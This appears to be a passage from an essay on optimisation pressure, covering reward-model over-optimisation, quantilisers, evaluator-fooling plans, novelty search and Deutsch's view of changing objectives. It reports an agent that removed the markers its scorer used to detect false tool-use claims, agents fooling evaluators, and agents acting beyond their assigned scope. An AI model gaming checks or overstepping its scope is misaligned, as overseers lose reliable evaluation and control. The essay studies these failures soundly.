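Suppose the candidates' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's score is the true value plus a random error that follows the same curve. A candidate picked at random is as likely to be underrated as overrated. But on average, the top scorer out of 100 scores about 3.5 and has a true value of only about 1.8. It came top partly because it was good and partly because the evaluator overrated it. Decision theorists call this tendency to overrate the top scorer the optimiser's curse.

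Selection can still help despite the curse. A true value of 1.8 is far better than the 0 expected from a random pick, though a perfect evaluator would have achieved 2.5. With errors of this kind, generating more candidates keeps improving the result, but by less than the scores indicate.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the evaluator scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right, but the remaining one is a trick that scores 10 and is really worth −5. The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring candidate.

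| Candidates (n) | Chance that a trick wins | Average true value | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.8 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −5.0 | 8.21 |

When an evaluator is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the average true value of the top-scoring candidate rises until there are about 50 candidates, where it peaks at 1.9. By 1,000 candidates, picking the top scorer is worse than taking the first candidate, so the evaluator is useful only for small searches.

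The last column measures how hard the selection pushes. Researchers compare the policy after selection, π, with the original generator, π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The KL divergence of the selected outputs from the generator's distribution is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs that the generator rarely produces. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. That output is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n.

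*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is an upper bound and can be far too high. If a generator has only two outputs, equally likely, best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws are bad. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The bound is close to the true value only when the generator has many different outputs. When the outputs vary little, drawing more candidates cannot move the policy far from the generator.

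### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. To measure it, researchers need to know the true value of every output, which is impractical when that value depends on human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against one of them, and tracked the scores the gold model gave the language model's outputs during optimisation.

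The gold score rose at first, then levelled off or fell, although the imitation's score suggested continuing progress. For reinforcement learning, a good fit to the gold score is

R = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √D

D is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20. The score falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100, and beyond about 148 the policy is worse than the starting policy.

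Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling produced both the gains and the losses at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did. They also tried a common safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the imitation's score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Merging the scorer and the generator does not remove the scorer's errors, and over-optimisation still occurs. Some newer methods have no separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, so the same network generates and scores answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true value, and found that the formula above fitted them too. Models with less capacity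 relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to favour high-scoring candidates without always picking the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softer version of best-of-n that does this. It also describes theoretical work showing that, if the reward model's error stays the same, ordinary best-of-n over-optimises once n is large.

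A developer can instead collect more human judgements, which makes the scorer more accurate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much this helps. In their mathematical model, the values of possible responses are independent of one another and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The policy learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs. Its average gain over the generator cannot exceed

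σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence allowed and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the developer has to quadruple it to double the gain. If the other term is smaller, more selection cannot raise the ceiling, and only more data can. Data raises it very slowly, though. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

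The second term shows precisely why new options are hard to vet. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses. Because the values are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so the best available estimate of its value is the average, even if the response is excellent. Real reward models do better because they generalise from similar responses, but they have less relevant evidence as an option becomes less familiar.

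Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest scorer, the best gold score rose almost linearly with √(log M), which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. However, log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the result is stronger evidence that returns diminish sharply than that this formula is right. The test also used a model instead of a person as the judge, and it selected among ready-made answers instead of training a policy.

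Aouad and colleagues note that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, though one paper they cite reports in its title that this does not eliminate the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as an evaluator, if it learns from the helper's output than if it optimises something largely independent of the helper. This is a reason to keep at least one check entirely out of training.

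Keeping a check out of training does not help much if the system can try again. Suppose a check misses 1 per cent of bad plans. A system that submits 100 different bad plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, even if it learns nothing from the rejections.

### Quantilisers

If the top score is the one most likely to be wrong, an agent could pick at random from the high-scoring options instead. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a 2016 conference paper and called such an agent a quantiliser.

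A quantiliser needs a fraction, q, and a trusted generator, γ, such as a model of what a person would do in the same position. It ranks γ's possible actions by their value under the objective, then draws one at random from the top q, in proportion to how likely γ was to produce it. To approximate a quantiliser with q = 0.01, an engineer could generate 10,000 plans from γ, keep the 100 with the highest scores and pick one of those at random.

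The method comes with a guarantee. Discarding all but the top q of the distribution multiplies the probability of the remaining actions by 1/q and that of the others by zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So if c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of γ

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that takes a random action from the top 10 per cent causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as following γ would. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer does not know what the harm is.

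MIRI's example of a dangerous maximiser is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the strategies a human trader might use would cause a crash. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would then have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. If the most profitable strategy causes a crash, a maximiser that finds it will cause one every time.

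Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. In this respect, best-of-100 is no riskier than a quantiliser with q = 0.01, though the method becomes dangerous when n is very large.

The strength of the guarantee depends on γ. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) states the necessary assumption that teachers do not often commit the kinds of failure they forget to penalise. If one human trading strategy in 50 caused a crash, multiplying by 100 would give a limit of 200 per cent, which rules nothing out. An imitation of people could also do rare things more often than people do, which would raise the limit in proportion to the error.

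Long sequences of decisions are also a problem. If an agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-step sequence could become 10^10 times as likely as it was under γ. Quantilising whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted generator for them. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilization*, an entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

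The guarantee also limits novelty, because the 1/q limit applies to every rare action and a brilliant idea is often as rare as a disastrous one. AlphaGo's move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that used those probabilities as γ would have played the move in that position at most 1% of the time. An idea with a probability of one in a billion would have at most a one in ten million chance, and an idea that γ could never produce would have none. MIRI accepts that the method reduces the benefits of advanced AI along with its risks.

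A quantiliser therefore cannot discover much more than its generator already could. To get more new ideas, a designer has to use either a smaller q, which weakens the guarantee, or a γ that proposes unusual options more often and is harder to trust.

### Searching for plans that an evaluator likes

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that agents should not be designed to try to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, because this gives them a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

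Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. One part proposes plans and another predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the proposer optimises for a high rating, a plan that only gets the evaluator to predict a billion diamonds scores as well as one that produces a billion. There are so many possible plans that some will almost certainly fool any evaluator that people know how to build. Turner thinks it very unlikely that anyone will train an evaluator that an equally intelligent agent cannot fool. Adding more evaluators would not change what the proposer optimises for.

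Turner compares two imaginary children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second child could get what he wants by deceiving her. Turner would therefore try to build an AI that cares about diamonds rather than about ratings of its plans.

He does not object to planning as such. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that seems best is using her judgement, but she is not trying to find a plan that will fool it. He also does not object to rewarding an agent during training, since the reward may shape what the agent wants without becoming the thing it wants. A comment on the essay adds that an agent could consider the likely results of its way of generating plans, as well as those of each plan. The agent would then realise that scoring every possible plan tends to turn up one that fools the scorer,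 and it would search in some other way.

Critics reply that Turner's alternative has the same weakness at an earlier stage. The trainers have to instil the right values, which requires judging the agent's behaviour during training. If the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of the camera and the trainers reward it by mistake, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue the wrong goal, with no evaluator left to stop it.

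They also think an evaluator could be better than Turner supposes. It only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot find its errors. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan, or even how the agent was trained, as well as the finished plan. It could also decline to rate anything it did not understand. Turner's supporters can answer that the agent would still be working against the evaluator, so safety would depend on the agent remaining unable to find the evaluator's errors as it improved.

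The critics add that considering only a few plans does not in itself make an agent safe. A generator must first select those plans from a vast number of possibilities, and whether they are safe depends on how it works. People fall for scams and join cults even though they do not usually set out to fool themselves. An agent that must match the inventiveness of a whole society would have to consider far more ideas than one person does, so it would encounter more bad ideas that look good.

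The experiments on over-optimisation support both sides in part. They confirm that strong selection finds a learned scorer's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling over-optimises even though it has no motives, so an agent with no wish to fool its evaluator can still act on the evaluator's errors if it considers enough candidates. Turner's argument is strongest against an agent that searches widely under a fixed, learned scorer. It is much weaker where the evaluator is exact, as with a proof checker, or where the agent has only a few simple actions to choose from.

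### Measuring the objective and checking its limits

An evaluator may measure how well an option serves the objective, or it may check whether the option breaks a limit that the objective leaves out. MIRI imagines a system meant to cure cancer that reduces the cancer rate by giving more people some other fatal disease. An evaluator that predicts cancer rates would approve this plan, and making its predictions more accurate would not help, because they are already correct. A check on total deaths would reject the plan.

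The safety case for vetting is that something examines a system's plans before they go ahead. This examination needs to check whether a plan stays within set limits, because an accurate measure of the objective only filters out plans that don't work, and the plans people most need protection from may work very well. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under test had taken harmful actions outside their assigned scope.

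If designers write a known limit into the objective as a penalty, the agent can trade it off against other gains. For example, it will break a rule that loses it 10 points when doing so gains 15. Rejecting such plans in a separate check prevents this trade-off. The agent also can't search for plans that get past the check, provided that it doesn't learn from rejections or keep resubmitting. In this sense the evaluator, too, can be independent of the objective, which is an advantage when checking limits.

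No check can enforce a limit that nobody thought of, except by luck or through a human reviewer's good sense. A quantiliser gives some protection against unforeseen harms, because its guarantee covers any harm that the trusted generator rarely causes.

Developers also have to test a limit check on the high-scoring plans that an optimiser tends to choose, because a test on randomly chosen plans can understate the risk. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful and the check misses 1 per cent of harmful plans. Among randomly chosen plans, one in 100,000 would be harmful and get through. But harmful shortcuts often score well. If all the harmful plans are among the top-scoring 1 per cent, then one in ten of those top plans is harmful, and one in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. The risk is 100 times higher, although the check still misses the same share of harmful plans.

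A strict check can also reject harmless plans. Suppose it rejects 5 per cent of them. Out of 100,000 plans chosen at random, it would rightly reject 99 and wrongly reject 4,995, so 98 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes. Unfamiliar plans would probably make up a large share of these, since there is less evidence that they are safe. Anyone who wants inventions from the system then has to go through the rejected plans by hand, and a few of those plans are harmful.

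## Whether the objective itself must be able to change

AlphaEvolve can rewrite a program but not the function that scores it. Deutsch believes no program with this limit could think as people do, because people invent new goals as well as new ways to reach them.

Deutsch holds that an agent must be able to decide that it was pursuing the wrong objective. This goes further than the claim that candidate options should come from a source that does not serve the objective, because chance or curiosity could supply such options to an agent whose objective never changes.

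### Objectives as ideas

Deutsch accepts that a fixed goal suits a chess program, whose constraints are fixed too. But someone trying to understand the world does not know all the constraints, and may need a better goal than the one she started with. He describes objectives as "ideas like any others", which people create during the search and keep improving. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that no criterion can certify an explanation as true, or even as probably true. Without such a criterion, nobody can write down the score a program should maximise while it looks for explanations.

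Deutsch concludes that anyone who wants to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can, will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. He expects that even testing the program during development could be counterproductive. He imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and tests it at the end of term, where a pupil who does what the examiner wants has hardly shown disobedience.

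The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's view that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested testing whether a future model could solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. But a system with a fixed objective might also pass, since one whose only objective was winning prizes would have a strong reason to choose quantum gravity.

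Whether an objective has changed often depends on how broadly it is stated. Suppose a hospital asks an engineer to shorten the queue at its blood-test clinic, and she finds that most of the patients could do the test at home. She has replaced her objective if it was a well-run clinic, but has only found a better means if it was the patients' health. A machine with a broad objective could likewise adopt and drop many narrower ones while the broad one stayed fixed. Deutsch needs to show that even the broadest objective must be open to revision, and his examples don't establish this. A player who gives up on winning to have a more interesting game, for instance, may have wanted to enjoy herself all along. The difficulty for his opponents is that a broad objective, such as patients' health, is much harder to score than a narrow one, such as the length of a queue.

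Some goals may not fit into a single score. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes earlier work on when a numerical reward can express a goal. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy five axioms, one of which requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Many people could not say how they rank these until they had to choose. An agent like that would be filling in its objective as it made choices. The paper recommends that researchers consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or open-ended goals, but does not conclude that goals must change. It also calls for more work on agents that keep adapting, since most research looks for a solution at which learning can stop.

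### A mind with one aim

Deutsch argues that the more a person's creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse that person becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he counts an AGI as a person. He finds this reassuring about safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a dangerous AI is one that turns the planet into paper clips. If Deutsch is right, such a machine would get stuck on problems it had not foreseen.

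Deutsch takes his evidence from prehistory. He argues that early humans must have been creative, because they could learn complicated skills only by guessing what other people were trying to do. Yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that taught children to dread any new behaviour and to want only the rewards of conformity.

This account of prehistory is hard to check, but even if it is right, those cultures punished novelty itself. They may show that an objective which penalises new ideas will prevent them. An agent that earns a point for every paper clip, however, has good reason to welcome a new way of making them. An agent that is bad at inventing can also do a great deal of damage with existing methods, and Deutsch himself lists enslaved AGIs among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use.

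### Searching for novelty

The best experimental evidence against following an objective comes from simulated robots. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) begins with the finger trap, a toy that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them; they must first be pushed together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, because a search that rewards only visible progress will not take that step.

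Their method, novelty search, evolves a population in the usual way but scores each individual by how unusual its behaviour is:

1. The program mutates and combines existing robot controllers, which are small neural networks, to produce new ones.
2. It runs each new controller and records the behaviour. In a maze, this is the place where the robot finishes.
3. It compares that behaviour with those of the current population and an archive of past ones, and works out a novelty score.
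4. Controllers with high scores become the parents of the next ones, and the program adds any whose score exceeds a threshold to the archive.

The novelty of a controller x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

With k = 3, a robot that finishes 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, the average of those distances. A robot stuck in a corner where dozens have already got stuck scores close to 0. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places that earlier robots reached.

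Lehman and Stanley tested the method in mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a conventional objective, which scored a robot higher the closer it finished to the goal. A third version chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random parents |
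|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,334 for the conventional objective. In the hard maze, the conventional objective did no better than chance, because it rewarded robots for reaching dead ends near the goal.

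Novelty search also did better than a search for distance at evolving simulated two-legged robots that walk. Its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved for distance. Walking requires a rhythm, but a robot that first tries to swing its legs rhythmically may fall over sooner than one that topples forwards. A search for distance discards the robot that swings its legs, but novelty search may keep it because it falls in a new way.

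In these experiments, Lehman and Stanley's program still had to check each robot against the designer's goal, reaching the end of the maze, so that it could stop when one succeeded. The program therefore used the objective to vet robots and a different score to guide the generation of new ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that a generator can do better when it is not guided directly by the objective. It is not evidence that the objective had to change, because the goal stayed the same throughout.

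### What counts as different

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. A robot could then wander into empty space, where every stopping place was new but gave no useful information about the maze. Neither method was much use, with one succeeding 5 times in 100 and the other 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other researchers found similar limits. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) tried a task with far more possible solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance. However, using novelty to keep the population diverse improved an ordinary search for performance. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a performance score to novelty search because a description of behaviour may include features irrelevant to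 the task.

A large description is not always a problem. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during each run in the original hard maze, which gave 400 numbers to compare, the search did about as well as before. A very crude description, which divided the maze into 16 rectangles and treated all robots in the same one as identical, also worked, but the search took over three times as long. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. That description can't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the right path if both are equally far from the goal.

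Somebody therefore has to decide which differences matter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the most challenging part of the method. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out that the designer needs to know which features of behaviour affect performance, though not how. They suggest treating two controllers as alike if their descendants have similar chances of performing well. Nobody can calculate those chances for a realistic problem, and even defining them requires the objective.

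In the maze, finishing position was a good measure of novelty because the task was to reach a position. If Lehman and Stanley had measured wheel noise instead, they might have bred robots that made many different noises but could not find the exit. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who set it up. The generator in these experiments was independent of the score for getting close to the goal, but the designers had shaped the generator partly from their knowledge of the goal.

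Novelty search may also improve the generator. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that novelty search produces individuals whose mutated offspring behave in many different ways, and that it continues to do so long after reaching the limits of the available behaviours. Such a population would be a good starting point if the task later changed.

### Keeping the best of each kind

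Quality-diversity methods search for many solutions that are both good and different from one another. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, each of which can hold one solution. The program picks a stored solution at random, changes it and tests the result. It stores the new solution if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse one. A mediocre solution can survive as long as it is the best in its cell, and its descendants may do well in other cells.

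Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. They classified ways of walking by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels for each leg. That makes

5^6 = 15,625

cells. A simulation filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it could find of each kind. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from this collection and usually found one that worked in under two minutes.

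This is a small counterexample to Deutsch's conclusion about single-minded agents. The robot had one fixed aim, to walk fast, and it overcame damage that the simulation had not included. It could do so because it had kept thousands of gaits that were not the best for an intact robot. But the designers had expected some kind of damage, so only the details were unforeseen.

AlphaEvolve's database borrows from MAP-Elites, but neither system keeps inventing indefinitely. According to an O'Reilly essay, even the evolutionary algorithms best at generating variety soon exhaust their search space, while nature has kept producing new forms. Researchers call this capacity for continued novelty open-endedness.

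In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI. They define it from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- Its output is novel. For any t, and any item T after it, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
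- Its output is learnable. If the observer sees more of the earlier items, so that t rises to t′, the error falls: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A clock fails the first condition because anyone who understands it can predict it indefinitely, and a television showing static fails the second because watching more of it never makes it easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues think that a model trained once on a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising its observers, so they propose combining such models with methods that keep generating new tasks and data.

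This definition of open-endedness concerns what a system produces and doesn't require its objective to change. Under it, AlphaGo counts as open-ended within its narrow domain, although its only objective was to win at Go. Whether a system qualifies also depends heavily on the observer. Go players could learn from AlphaGo's surprising moves, but an observer looking for novelty outside Go would have found none.

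The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) applies these ideas to programs that write software. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has it rewrite its own code and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents' success rate on one set of tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse, and some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. TTT-Discover (2026) also returns to solutions it has neglected. In both systems the stepping stones can look unpromising, as Lehman and Stanley would expect, but people chose the final scoring measure before the search began.

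### Paying an agent to learn

The main reply to Deutsch is that a fixed objective can include a reward for discovery. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposes to reward an agent whenever it gets better at compressing what it has observed. Compression and prediction are closely related, because an agent that can predict most of its observations needs to store only the exceptions. The reward for curiosity is

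r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, p_old and p_new are its compression programs before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each one needs to describe h. Both programs have to describe the same observations, since a longer history would otherwise look like a loss of skill. The designer can add this reward to one for the assigned task.

The figures in this table are invented. Each recording takes up 1,000 bits before any compression.

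| What the agent observes | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar song | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| The same song, after many hearings | 600 | 595 | 5 |

An agent rewarded for simple observations would stay in the dark, while one rewarded for surprise would keep watching the noise. A 2018 experiment came close to the second case. Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for its prediction errors and put a television in its maze, showing random pictures that the agent could change. The agent then learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly. Schmidhuber's formula avoids both problems because it rewards learning, and the agent can learn nothing more from either the dark or the noise.

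Rewarding an agent for improving its compression program has its own difficulties. The program may take many steps to improve, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward. The reward also shrinks as a subject becomes familiar, and ordinary reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to cope with that. If a pattern is too hard for the agent's learning method, the agent cannot tell it from noise and will stop exploring it, even if it is important. Schmidhuber suggests that Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop songs for a similar reason, because many listeners cannot hear the pattern. A subject can also be easy to learn but useless, so a cleaning robot might get more reward from studying the wallpaper than from washing up, unless the designer balanced the rewards correctly.

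An agent may not need a separate reward for curiosity. Schmidhuber notes that a theoretically optimal learner could find out for itself whether curiosity helps it earn its other rewards. It would then explore only as a means to those rewards. Such a learner needs an impossible amount of computation, which is one reason to build in some curiosity from the start. Schmidhuber also claims that art and science are by-products of the drive to compress, but he supports this with examples, including two of his own drawings, and reports no experiment.

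### Whether novelty is another objective

Lehman and Stanley present novelty search as a search without an objective, but they also say it "explicitly maximizes novelty", which is an objective in the ordinary sense. The formula for the novelty score, ρ(x), stays the same throughout, and only the scores change as the archive fills up. Bowman and Grindrod identify two "meta-objectives" of such a search in *Desperately Searching for Something* (2022): to spread out across the space and to leave no large gaps in it. These conflict, and both take more computation as the number of dimensions grows. With ten divisions in each dimension, a two-dimensional space has 100 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million.

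Novelty differs from most objectives in that no behaviour can satisfy it for long. Reaching the goal of the maze earns a robot a high score the first time, but a low one once other robots have done the same. This keeps the search moving, so dead ends don't trap it. Bowman and Grindrod still favour searching for novelty, because setting an objective beforehand commits people to the kinds of progress they can already foresee.

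Novelty search doesn't meet Deutsch's demand that an AGI be able to choose its own ends, because it replaces one fixed score with another. He thinks it would be immoral to create an AGI that could not help playing chess, and one that could not help seeking novelty would be no freer. The success of novelty search shows that the final objective can be a bad guide to the next step, but designers can accept that without letting a machine choose its own ends.

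### Fixed ends and inventive means

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, shows how much of an agent could change while its objective stays fixed. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) describes a program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. The user can choose any utility function, and the program must prove that a change will increase its utility before making it. The machine evaluates each proposed change by its current utility function, so it would normally have no reason to adopt a different one. The parent in Byrnes's example avoids nihilist philosophy for the same reason. The need for proofs makes the design impractical, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

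Bostrom stated the general idea in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. If this is right, a system could be highly inventive about means while its only final goal is to make paper clips. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not predict which goals a particular training method will produce or whether those goals will stay the same.

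If Deutsch is right, by contrast, nobody can hold a highly inventive agent to one goal without damaging its ability to invent. Designers therefore could not make such an agent safe by specifying the right objective. Deutsch would instead treat making an AGI as something like raising a child, and would give it full "human" rights and a place in an open society. He expects that most AGIs would then be as peaceful as most people, though he agrees that they could be as dangerous as humans. This is a considerable gamble, because an agent that is free to improve its goals could also make them worse.

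On the opposite view, a system can be inventive while its objective stays fixed. A designer could then, in principle, give it a good objective and expect it to keep that objective. But a system with a bad objective would be just as inventive, even if it pursued nothing else. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a small example. Its developers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. The agent had found a new way to meet a fixed objective, but it was no use to the developers.

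Present systems count against the broadest form of Deutsch's claim. Hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes, and AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, while their objectives stayed the same. Deutsch could reply that these programs are narrow and that his claim is about minds that can take up any problem. No present result settles that, because people still choose the problems and often revise the objectives, as the experts working with AlphaEvolve did, and such revision may be an essential part of invention.

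A direct test would compare two otherwise identical agents, only one of which could revise its objective, but the results would be hard to score. Scoring both agents on the original objective favours the one that cannot change it, while if each is scored on its own objective, the agent that can revise its objective can succeed by switching to an easier one.
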